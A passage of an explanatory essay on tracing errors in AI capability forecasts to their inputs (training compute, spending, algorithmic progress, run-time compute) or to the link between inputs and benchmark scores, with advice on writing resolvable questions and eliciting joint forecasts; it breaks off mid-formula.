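# Finding the source of errors in AI capability forecasts by asking for their inputs

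## What an AI capability forecast depends on and where its error can lie

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. Governments and companies lean on such forecasts when they plan safety rules or investment, and they mostly care about one number, the headline forecast. Often that number is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which people compare AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts. They saw a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. (The experts answered before most of the models of 2026 came out.)

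Other forecasts have a date as their headline result. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a model of when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The median date was 2029 and the probability of arrival by 2030 was 57%, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Epoch's researchers warned that these figures extrapolated past trends and were not their overall view.

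Behind a headline of either kind stand other quantities, such as how much money companies will spend on training. An intermediate quantity on which the headline depends is an input. The forecaster also needs a belief about what headline result given inputs would produce, and that belief is the link. Epoch's model has both in plain sight. For each future year it multiplies projected spending on a training run ($I_t$) by the computation a dollar will buy ($F_t$) and by the gain from better algorithms ($A_t$), then compares the product with an estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need ($T$). AI counts as transformative in the first year in which

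$$A_t \, I_t \, F_t > T.$$

The quantities on the left are inputs. The requirement $T$ is the link, because it sets how much input is enough. In July 2023 Epoch changed the link by shifting $T$ downwards, reasoning that its method gave an upper bound. In October it changed an input, the growth of spending, after deciding that the trend among all significant training runs was a better guide than the trend among the very largest.

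### The usual inputs

Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to work it out: from the hardware and the training time, or from the model's architecture and the amount of data. For a forecast the hardware route is usually the handier one, since it starts from money. Spending, the price of compute and the length of the run combine like this:

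$$\text{training compute} = \frac{\text{spending per day}}{\text{price per operation}} \times \text{days of training}$$

For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a length of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, 70,000 chips cost about 3.4 million dollars a day. A 120-day run would then use roughly 200 million chip-hours and cost about 400 million dollars. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed round number), the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because these quantities multiply, a forecaster who is wrong about the length of the run by a factor of two is wrong about training compute by the same factor, unless an opposite mistake about spending or price cancels it.

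If "spending" means the total cost of the run, it already includes the effect of the run's length, so multiplying by days would count the length twice. Epoch AI's estimates of training cost include the length this way, because they multiply chip-hours by a rental price. Its 2023 model has no separate run length and uses the working life of a chip instead. "Price" is ambiguous too, since Epoch AI measures chip performance per dollar of purchase price in one series and uses rental prices elsewhere.

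These inputs also affect one another. A developer with a fixed deadline can start late with better chips, or start early and train for longer. Epoch's researchers calculated that if hardware improves at a rate $g$ a year, the best run lasts $1/g$ years, as described in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that disputes the idea. By that reasoning, a forecaster who changes their estimate of hardware progress should also change their estimate of run length.

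Training data is a separate input from compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grows by a factor of about 5.

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as how much more capability the same compute yields each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which gives the compute that the old algorithms would have needed to reach the same capability. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years.

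The 3 in that calculation is far less certain than the 5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between 3 and 4 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets 16 to 60 times by following the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, with later stages of training included. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Replacing the 3 with 10 in the example above raises two years of growth to 2,500 times, more than ten times the earlier answer, without changing the assumptions about spending or chips.

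A deeper problem with effective compute is that the multiplication assumes an algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. The same Epoch essay cites an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These experiments were tiny compared with real models, but if the pattern holds at that larger scale, part of what people measure as algorithmic progress is a by-product of more compute. The essay also argues that better data accounts for much of the rest, so inputs labelled "algorithms" and "data" may overlap. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute and describes it as a simplification.

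The remaining input is the compute a model uses when it runs. So-called reasoning systems work through a problem step by step before answering, and spending more compute on those steps improves the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this added compute and from post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training, rather than from larger models. A forecast based only on training compute omits the compute used at run time.

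### Where the error can lie

Suppose a driver has 180 km to go, expects to average 90 km/h and predicts a journey of two hours. It takes three.

Perhaps the traffic was heavy and the average speed was 60 km/h. At that speed, the driver's calculation gives three hours, which is how long the trip took. The whole error is then input error, the part that disappears when one replaces the forecast inputs with the actual ones.

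Or perhaps the car did cover 180 km at 90 km/h while moving, but the driver stopped for an hour to eat. The inputs were right, but the rule that time equals distance divided by speed was wrong for this journey because it left out stops. This is link error, the part of a miss that remains when you put the actual inputs through the forecaster's link.

A forecast can also be incoherent, meaning that its headline doesn't follow from the forecaster's own inputs and link. For example, the driver might put the distance at 180 km and the speed at 90 km/h, and accept that time is distance over speed, but still predict an arrival in ninety minutes. Those beliefs imply two hours. If the journey does take two hours, the half-hour error comes from the mismatch between the driver's headline and beliefs, not from the inputs or the link.

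Chance makes the source of an error harder to find. A burst tyre can add an hour to a drive that was sensibly forecast, and a benchmark score can depend on whether a company releases its new model a week before or a week after the closing date. The error that remains after correcting the inputs therefore combines link error and chance, and one miss isn't enough to separate them. A run of misses in the same direction is better evidence of link error, provided they don't all result from the same chance event. Errors can also cancel. If the driver travels at 120 km/h and stops for half an hour, the trip takes exactly as long as forecast, even though the forecast was wrong about both the speed and the stops.

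For AI, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker show how far one input can move a headline in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Their headline quantity is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR: the length of task, in the time a human professional would need, that an AI system completes half the time. They write the link as

$$Y = F(AC),$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ training compute and $A$ the algorithmic multiplier. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, which rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, a horizon of one month arrives in 2029. If it follows OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down from about 2028, the date becomes 2033. The function $F$ is the same in both cases. Someone who shared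 this link and expected the old trend in compute to continue would, in the slower world, be four years too early through input error alone.

Links can also be tested, though the evidence is patchier. Whitfill and colleagues studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which compute varied while the algorithms stayed roughly fixed. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a nearly straight line with compute, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not treat the result as decisive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Owen which found that average performance across benchmarks is fairly predictable from compute. Single abilities can be harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. A forecaster may therefore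 have a decent link for a broad average but a poor one for a particular test.

Error from an omitted input is also counted as link error. A forecaster in 2024 who predicted training compute exactly, but did not foresee how much models would gain from thinking longer, would have forecast too low even though every stated input was correct. Calling this a link error would be accurate but incomplete, because the remedy would be to add the missing input.

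### Why the location matters

If we know only that a forecast was wrong, it is hard to tell what to change. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters, underestimated several benchmark scores. They may have expected too little compute, or expected the right amount but underestimated how much it would improve the scores.

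If the inputs are wrong, forecasters need better data on spending, chips and algorithms, and every other forecast that used the same figures needs to be checked again. If the link between inputs and capability is wrong, they need a better theory of how capability arises, and counting chips more carefully will not help. Incoherent answers suggest a problem with how the questions were asked, which can be addressed, for example, by showing forecasters what their answers imply and letting them revise.

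The distinction is just as useful for sorting out disagreements before any forecast has resolved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues review the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and its human authors checked. They say the central dispute is arguably whether more compute and data, fed to existing kinds of model, will be enough for general intelligence. That dispute is mostly about the link, since two people can agree on every training run between now and 2030 and still differ by decades on when general intelligence will arrive. Sarma and colleagues also rate compute trends as a more robust signal than the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more compute and data), and rate specific predicted dates lowest of the three. Their ratings concern how consistent and independent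 each signal is, so they don't prove that links cause most misses, but they give some reason to look for errors there.

### Forecasters who may use no inputs

All of this assumes that forecasters derive their headline from inputs through a link, but many may not. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a forecaster can extend that trend without considering chips or algorithms. If asked for training compute in 2028, the same forecaster will probably give an answer, but they may have made it up on the spot, and it may have played no part in their headline. If so, tracing the headline's error to that answer would attribute the forecast to reasoning the forecaster never did.

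Forecasting directly from headline scores may be reasonable. Scores are public, while companies often keep their training compute secret, and published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to Epoch AI. A forecast that multiplies several uncertain inputs can easily be worse than a straight line through past scores, which already reflect the inputs' combined effect. Sarma and colleagues count grounding in observable data among the strengths of trend extrapolation, and note that similar methods did reasonably well with Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

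Some evidence suggests that asking people how much inputs matter can produce poor answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if each of five inputs had been half as large. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. But far more respondents than the survey team expected said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, and the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. This is weak evidence about skilled forecasters, because it comes from one awkward question put to researchers, many of whom have no practice in forecasting.

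The usual reply is that extending a straight line depends on inputs whether or not the forecaster thinks of them. The forecaster is assuming that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. If compute growth slows, that assumption could make the forecast too early by four years, the gap between 2029 and 2033 in the work of Whitfill and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues report signs that the time horizon has lately been growing faster than the seven-month trend, and a forecaster who has only the line cannot tell whether more compute, better algorithms or luck explains this.

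I think the objection still limits what a diagnosis can show, despite the reply. A forecaster's stated inputs and link are beliefs they are willing to endorse, and one can check those beliefs against events however the forecaster arrived at the headline. But even if those beliefs fit the headline, they may not have caused it, since a forecaster can choose inputs afterwards to fit a headline they already had.

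## Choosing the inputs and writing questions that can be resolved

A forecaster who has to state twenty inputs will probably make up more of them than one who has to state four, so the list should be short. An input belongs on the list if a different value would change the headline forecast, forecasters disagree about it, someone can measure it by the deadline, and it does not repeat another input.

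Disagreement matters because an input that everyone forecasts alike cannot explain why one person's headline forecast was better than another's. Such an input can still explain why everyone missed in the same direction, so it is safer to keep the question if forecasters agree on a quantity that the evidence leaves very uncertain.

When inputs overlap, it is easy to count one mistaken belief as several errors. Spending on AI, sales of AI chips and training compute tend to rise together, so a forecaster who wrongly expects a boom will get all three wrong. It is better to ask for training compute alone, or to ask for spending and price and calculate the compute from them.

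Sometimes the tests conflict. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with no extra chips or human researchers. They did so in 49% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress, which Tadepalli takes from published estimates of algorithmic progress, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning all the other inputs would remove 24%, and the remainder presumably depends on how the inputs combine. Efficiency progress is therefore the input most worth asking about, but it is also one of the hardest to check, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten, more than for any other input.

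### Ranking questions by value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute has a way to measure how much the answer to a question would change someone's mind. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how its staff asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) in interviews for plausible events that would greatly shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The answers became 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and after that screening 13 went on to a longer survey, with about 20 minutes per question.

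The score is called value of information. If $U$ is the outcome people ultimately care about and $c$ is a "yes" to the candidate question, it is

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U|\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Dividing the result by the value of learning $U$ itself gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

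Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some model will pass a benchmark threshold by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that a training run will exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by then. The forecaster puts the chance of passing at 80% if such a run happens and 30% if it doesn't. The question about the run scores 18% of the maximum. A question about an event that has a 1% chance of happening but would raise the forecast to 99% scores less than 1%, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn only that the event didn't happen.

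McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, scored 6.3%. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.7%, and one about restrictions on compute scored 0.1%. The scores come from eight people, and many high-scoring questions had their averages raised by a single strong opinion. The one-minute forecasts also predicted the later scores only weakly. The scores are for forecasts of extinction by 2100, and revenue might matter much more to a forecast of benchmark scores in 2028.

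To help trace a miss, a candidate input must help produce the headline outcome as well as score highly. The institute required only that a question be informative about the outcome, not that it concern a cause. Next year's result on a similar benchmark would be very informative about the headline outcome, but it is produced by the same inputs, so knowing it would not explain why the headline forecast was wrong.

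The Forecasting Research Institute also scores questions by how far the answer would narrow a disagreement between two people. This score, called value of discrimination, is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they would expect to have after learning the answer. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, that would shift their views on existential catastrophe. One of the best would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The organisers did not ask how the answers would correlate, so nobody knows whether ten such questions would close half the gap or little more than a single question would.

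McCaslin and colleagues did ask about combinations of answers to four top-scoring questions. This required 16 scenarios per forecaster, and each additional question would double that number.

The same idea works for inputs that are quantities rather than yes-or-no events, such as compute and algorithmic progress, if we compare their spreads. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval for yearly growth in training compute is 3 to 7 times, and they adopt Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times for algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, if the two are independent and roughly bell-shaped, algorithmic progress accounts for about 94% of the variance in next year's growth in effective compute. Knowing the growth in training compute exactly would therefore barely narrow the headline forecast.

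### Measuring compute, spending and data

Epoch AI's database is the usual source for training compute, but it has large gaps. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR's time horizons covered only closed systems, and just seven systems had both figures. The sample is one researcher's selection, not a census, but the missing compute figures are for the kind of model that usually produces the headline results. Forecasters also can't treat the gaps as random, because companies choose what to disclose.

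Even when estimates of an input exist, its definition matters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 4 times a year over the past decade, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5 times for the most compute-intensive models. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of about 1,000 and the second to about 3,000. If the forecaster has one series in mind and the question resolves on the other, the difference will look like an input error.

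The price of compute changes much more steadily. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the compute that a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. A forecaster who used 1.3 or 1.7 instead would misestimate compute per dollar by less than 30% after two years, so a short-term forecast hardly needs a question about this input.

Questions about spending are harder to resolve, because the total capital spending that listed companies report covers far more than one training run. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list figures they would like AI companies to publish, including how research budgets divide among staff, data, experiments and running AI models for research. A question about any of these figures would be valuable, but at present resolving it would depend on a leak or a voluntary announcement.

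The amount of training data is easy to count in tokens (words or pieces of words) if the developer publishes the figure. Data quality may matter more, but it has no agreed unit. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT and kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute. A token count would explain little of this. A practical approach is to ask only for the size of the largest disclosed dataset, and to tell forecasters that gains from better data count as algorithmic progress.

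### Algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by comparing models that differ in date, compute and ability, and their estimate depends on what they hold fixed.

The best-known figure, about 3 times a year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. As MIRI points out, it covers 2012 to 2023 and concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI recalculated its 95% interval on newer data as 1.5 to 64. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, which is close to the central figure from Ho and colleagues.

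The figure of about 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its team first put models on a common scale of capability, and then assumed that

$$C = k \log F + b,$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ training compute, $b$ the quality of the algorithms, and $k$ the amount of capability that extra compute buys. Estimating $k$ takes models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. The team had three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and the average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

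$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

Most of the uncertainty comes from $k$. The estimate is 4× a year based on Llama 2 and 20× based on Llama 3.1. If compute adds less capability, more of the observed improvement has to come from algorithms. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs, and including statistical error widened the range to between 1× and 50×. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×.

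MIRI's data has a fitted line for each level of capability. The median slope of these lines is 16 times a year, and an average with subjective weights is 60. Both figures measure catch-up progress, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to match an ability that some model may already have. The post's overall forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

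Such lines are often based on only a few models. In an extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Projected over a year, that would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. One assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times the true rate.

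A forecaster expects algorithms to improve 10-fold a year for two years, a 100-fold gain in total. Their forecast of training compute is right, but their headline forecast is wrong. The gain they expected from algorithms was too large if the actual rate was 3-fold a year, which gives a 9-fold gain, and too small if it was 60-fold a year, which gives a 3,600-fold gain. Whoever diagnoses the error can therefore choose an estimate that blames this input, whether the headline forecast was too high or too low.

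If algorithms improve 60-fold a year rather than 3-fold, the difference is 1.3 orders of magnitude after one year and 2.6 after two. Training compute that grows 5-fold a year gains only 1.4 orders of magnitude in two years. The uncertainty about algorithms is thus nearly twice the contribution of compute, and nobody can tell an error smaller than this uncertainty from an error in the link between inputs and capabilities.

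Part of the spread comes from different definitions, so a question should specify one. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this by asking about efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Specifying a definition makes the question resolvable but does not remove the uncertainty, because the range of 1 to 50 already comes from a single method. The input is still worth keeping. Epoch AI cites an argument that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI was more than a decade too late because her estimate of algorithmic progress was too low.

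Forecast questions can avoid this difficulty by asking what a given amount of compute will achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper range of benchmark scores at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted the curve on earlier generations and tested it on later ones. It remained accurate on four of six tasks, with a coverage error below 2%, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. Taken at face value, the stable curves imply very little progress in efficiency on those four tasks, so the choice of task may matter as much as the choice of method.

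A survey could, for example, ask forecasters to predict the best score in 2028 of any open-weight model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. This question doesn't require a separate estimate of algorithmic progress. But the answer combines algorithmic progress with the link between inputs and scores, so if the forecast is wrong, nobody can tell how much of the error came from each.

### Inputs that are easy to leave out

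A forecast based on a growth rate also needs a starting value, and forecasters may not share one. Two people who both expect 5-fold growth a year, but start from 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, will give dates about seven months apart for reaching any higher level. Public sources do not settle which starting value is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A survey can either supply the starting value or ask for it. If it does neither, a disagreement about how much compute is used today will look like a disagreement about future growth.

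Post-training is a bigger omission. Epoch AI's collection of estimates includes individual techniques that usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and a gain of roughly 10 times from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. For the yearly trend, Epoch AI found little beyond an informal figure of 3 times from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Too few companies publish their post-training compute to work out a reliable trend. Until more do, it makes sense to state whether "training compute" and "algorithmic progress" include post-training, and not to ask for it as a separate number.

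Compute at run time affects the score even when the model doesn't change. Costa warns that tests with a fixed budget can understate what some systems can do or change how systems rank. The budget therefore has to be either an input that forecasters predict or a condition in the headline question. A condition, such as a maximum cost per task, is easier to check.

Decisions about release can also make the headline forecast wrong. Suppose the headline is the best score of any publicly available model on 31 December 2027, and a company finishes a much stronger model in October but holds it back until February for safety tests. The headline forecast will be too high even if the forecasts of compute and algorithms are right. One could ask how many months will pass between the end of training and release, but outsiders often can't tell when training ended. If the headline covered unreleased models,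 the company would still have to publish the score before the question could be resolved. At the least, forecasters should say how likely they think a long delay is.

### When the headline drives the inputs

So far the inputs have come first and capability has followed. Some of the influence runs the other way. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and they also help researchers to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues represent such loops with elasticities: $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that a 1% rise in $X$ causes. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it improves, and $C$ capability. With compute and human labour held fixed, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

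$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The product in the middle represents the loop through capability, in which better algorithms produce a better model, which speeds up the search for algorithms. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues found that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the actual effect since coding agents arrived at about 9%, and think it has been growing.

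Even a loop that weak can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 has a good forecast of compute but a link that is too pessimistic. By 2027, models are better than they expected. Revenue rises as a result, companies order more chips, and in 2029 training compute is twice what the forecaster predicted. Replacing the forecast compute with the actual compute now removes much of the error, so the miss is diagnosed as input error. But the forecaster missed the extra compute only because their link had underestimated the 2027 models.

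Unexpected capability gains can lead companies to buy more compute, but this effect is limited over short horizons because companies have to order chips and build data centres well in advance. For longer horizons, it helps to also ask forecasters for capability and compute at an intermediate date. If capability exceeded the forecast first and compute did so only later, the extra compute was probably a result of the capability gains.

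Compute and algorithms are also linked. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research, with some small experiments, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Someone who expects compute growth to slow should therefore also expect less algorithmic progress, and a survey with separate questions about each won't capture this link.

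### The same care for the headline

Suppose a model scores 63% on a benchmark with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99% with another harness on the same day. The first harness might run every company's model the same way, while the second uses features the developer built for its own model.

A forecast of 65% for that day would be either nearly perfect or 34 points too low depending on the harness, with the same inputs in both cases. If the question did not name the harness, whoever wrote it would be responsible for the apparent error.

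Costa lists what a score depends on besides the model: the benchmark and its version, how the model is prompted or run, the compute budget, the grading method, and the date. A change of version alone can shift a trend. METR revised its time-horizon test, and for the seven systems Costa could compare, a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The figure is uncertain because there are so few systems, but a forecaster who extended the old trend could still look too cautious on the new version even if their reasoning was sound.

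### Rewriting an input question

The question "How much more efficient will AI algorithms be by the end of 2027?" has no starting date, level of capability or source for resolving it, and "efficient" could refer to training a model or to running it. Forecasters who answered 3 and 60 might expect the same progress but have read the question differently.

When the question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute faced a vague idea like this, they drafted several versions. For each they considered how well it captured the idea, whether anyone could resolve it, and how it might resolve wrongly. They also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain. Applied to the question above, that approach might give:

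> Consider open-weight language models that score at least as high as DeepSeek-V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and for which Epoch AI estimates training compute. Let X be the lowest estimate among those released by 31 December 2026, and Y the lowest among those released by 31 December 2027. What will X divided by Y be? The question resolves using Epoch AI's figures as of 31 March 2028. Models trained on another model's outputs are eligible, but only their own training compute counts. The question is void if fewer than five open-weight models released in 2027 have both an index score and a compute estimate.

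The question covers only open-weight models because their training compute is usually available. The threshold is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, rather than a fixed number, so rescaling the index does not affect the question. X and Y come from the same day's figures, so a change in Epoch AI's methods affects both. The last rule guards against getting an answer of 1 just because nobody tested the new models.

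The question still has some weaknesses. A small model could reach the threshold partly by using a lot of compute at run time, and the whole gain would count as algorithmic progress. The ratio also measures catch-up among open models, so a forecaster whose headline forecast depends on progress at the frontier has to say how they think the two rates are related. Otherwise, the question will test a number that wasn't an input to their forecast.

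## Asking for the inputs and the headline together

Forecasters who have just spent half an hour on chips and algorithms may give a different headline forecast from the one they would have given cold. Usually the error worth tracing is that of the forecast they would have made anyway, so the interviewer should ask for the headline before mentioning any inputs. A workable protocol has four steps:

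1. The forecaster gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the headline quantity, and the probability that it will pass some threshold.
2. The forecaster gives the same three percentiles for each input.
3. The forecaster gives the headline again, on the supposition that an input turns out low, middling or high.
4. The interviewer shows the forecaster what the answers imply together, lets them revise any of them, and keeps both versions.

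Take a forecaster whose headline is the best score on some benchmark at the end of 2028. They give a 30% chance that it will exceed 70%. For the training compute of the largest run by then, their three percentiles are 2 × 10²⁷, 6 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Supposing the lowest of these, they put the chance of passing 70% at 20%. For the middle value they say 45%, and for the highest 75%. A common approximation gives the three percentiles weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the conditional answers imply an overall chance of

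$$0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.465.$$

The forecaster said 30%, but their other answers imply about 47%. Perhaps they answered the conditional questions carelessly, or perhaps the 30% was a hunch that didn't account for compute.

Step 4 gives forecasters a chance to resolve this, though they may not take it. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, mention an earlier experiment in which people saw two estimates of the same quantity that they had reached by different methods. Their revised estimates generally fell between the two. A revised forecast of 38% in the example could therefore be a compromise that leaves the underlying mistake in place, so it helps to ask for a sentence explaining each change. Both sets of answers need keeping, because revision removes incoherence that may be worth measuring, while the revised answers are closer to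 what the forecaster believes on reflection.

The wording of step 3 matters because respondents can read it in two ways. "Suppose training compute is only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP" could mean that everything else goes as expected. It could also mean that compute came out low for some reason, such as disappointing sales of AI products, in which case algorithmic progress would probably be slow too. The second reading gives a lower headline forecast. Either reading is usable if the question specifies it, but otherwise the survey will mix answers based on both.

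The interviewer must also decide whether to use each forecaster's own low, middle and high values or the same values for everyone. A forecaster's own percentiles are natural for that person, but shared values make answers easier to compare. Shared values should cover a wide range. If the actual input falls outside it, someone will have to guess how the forecaster's link between the input and the headline continues beyond the range.

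When the headline is a date, the question format should also be the same in steps 1 and 3. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked half of its respondents for the probability of a milestone by given years, and the other half for the year by which the milestone would reach given probabilities. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. A forecaster who gets one format in step 1 and the other in step 3 might look incoherent only because the format changed.

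### From separate forecasts to a joint one

The answers to steps 1 and 2 are separate forecasts. Unlike a joint forecast, they don't describe how the quantities move together.

A forecaster's interval for the product of two inputs depends on how the inputs are correlated, as well as on the interval for each. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval for the growth of training compute over two years is 8 to 80 times, and their interval for the gain from better algorithms is 3 to 30 times. Their product, the growth in effective compute, has a median of about 240 times. If the two inputs are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval for the product is 47 to 1,220 times. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 24 to 2,400 times.

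The dependence between inputs also affects how to interpret a forecasting error. Say compute grows only 8-fold. A forecaster who thinks the inputs are independent still expects a gain of about 9.5-fold from algorithms, while one who thinks they have a correlation of 0.8 now expects about 3.8-fold. If the actual gain is 4-fold, the first forecaster was wrong about both compute and algorithms. The second was wrong only about compute and correctly predicted how slower compute growth would affect algorithms.

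Another gap arises when the inputs come from forecasters but the link between inputs and headline comes from someone else. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares answers about individual inputs from participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the inputs of Epoch AI's model of transformative AI. Running the model on the participants' answers would show what those answers imply under Epoch AI's link, which the participants may not share.

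Conditional percentiles are the most direct way to learn about dependence. The interviewer asks for the median gain from algorithms on the supposition that compute grows 8-fold, and again for 80-fold. If the answers are 4 and 22, and the quantities are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\log(22/4)}{\log(30/3)} \approx 0.74.$$

The numerator is how far the forecaster's median for algorithms moves when compute goes from its 10th to its 90th percentile, and the denominator is the distance between the forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles for algorithms. The forecaster answers two questions per pair of inputs and never has to think about correlation.

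Asking for the correlation itself takes only one question, but few people have a feel for what 0.74 means. An easier version is: "If compute comes in above your median, how likely is it that algorithmic progress does too?" Under the same assumptions the answer should be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 50% for independent inputs and about 77% for a correlation of 0.74. With three or more inputs, stated correlations can contradict one another. If compute has a correlation of 0.9 with algorithms and algorithms have one of 0.9 with data, then compute and data must have one of at least 0.62. A forecaster who says 0.3 for that last pair has described an impossible world, and will probably need help to repair it.

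A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. If $F_X(x)$ is the probability that the first quantity is at most $x$, and $F_Y(y)$ the same for the second, then

$$P(X \le x,\; Y \le y) = C\big(F_X(x), F_Y(y)\big),$$

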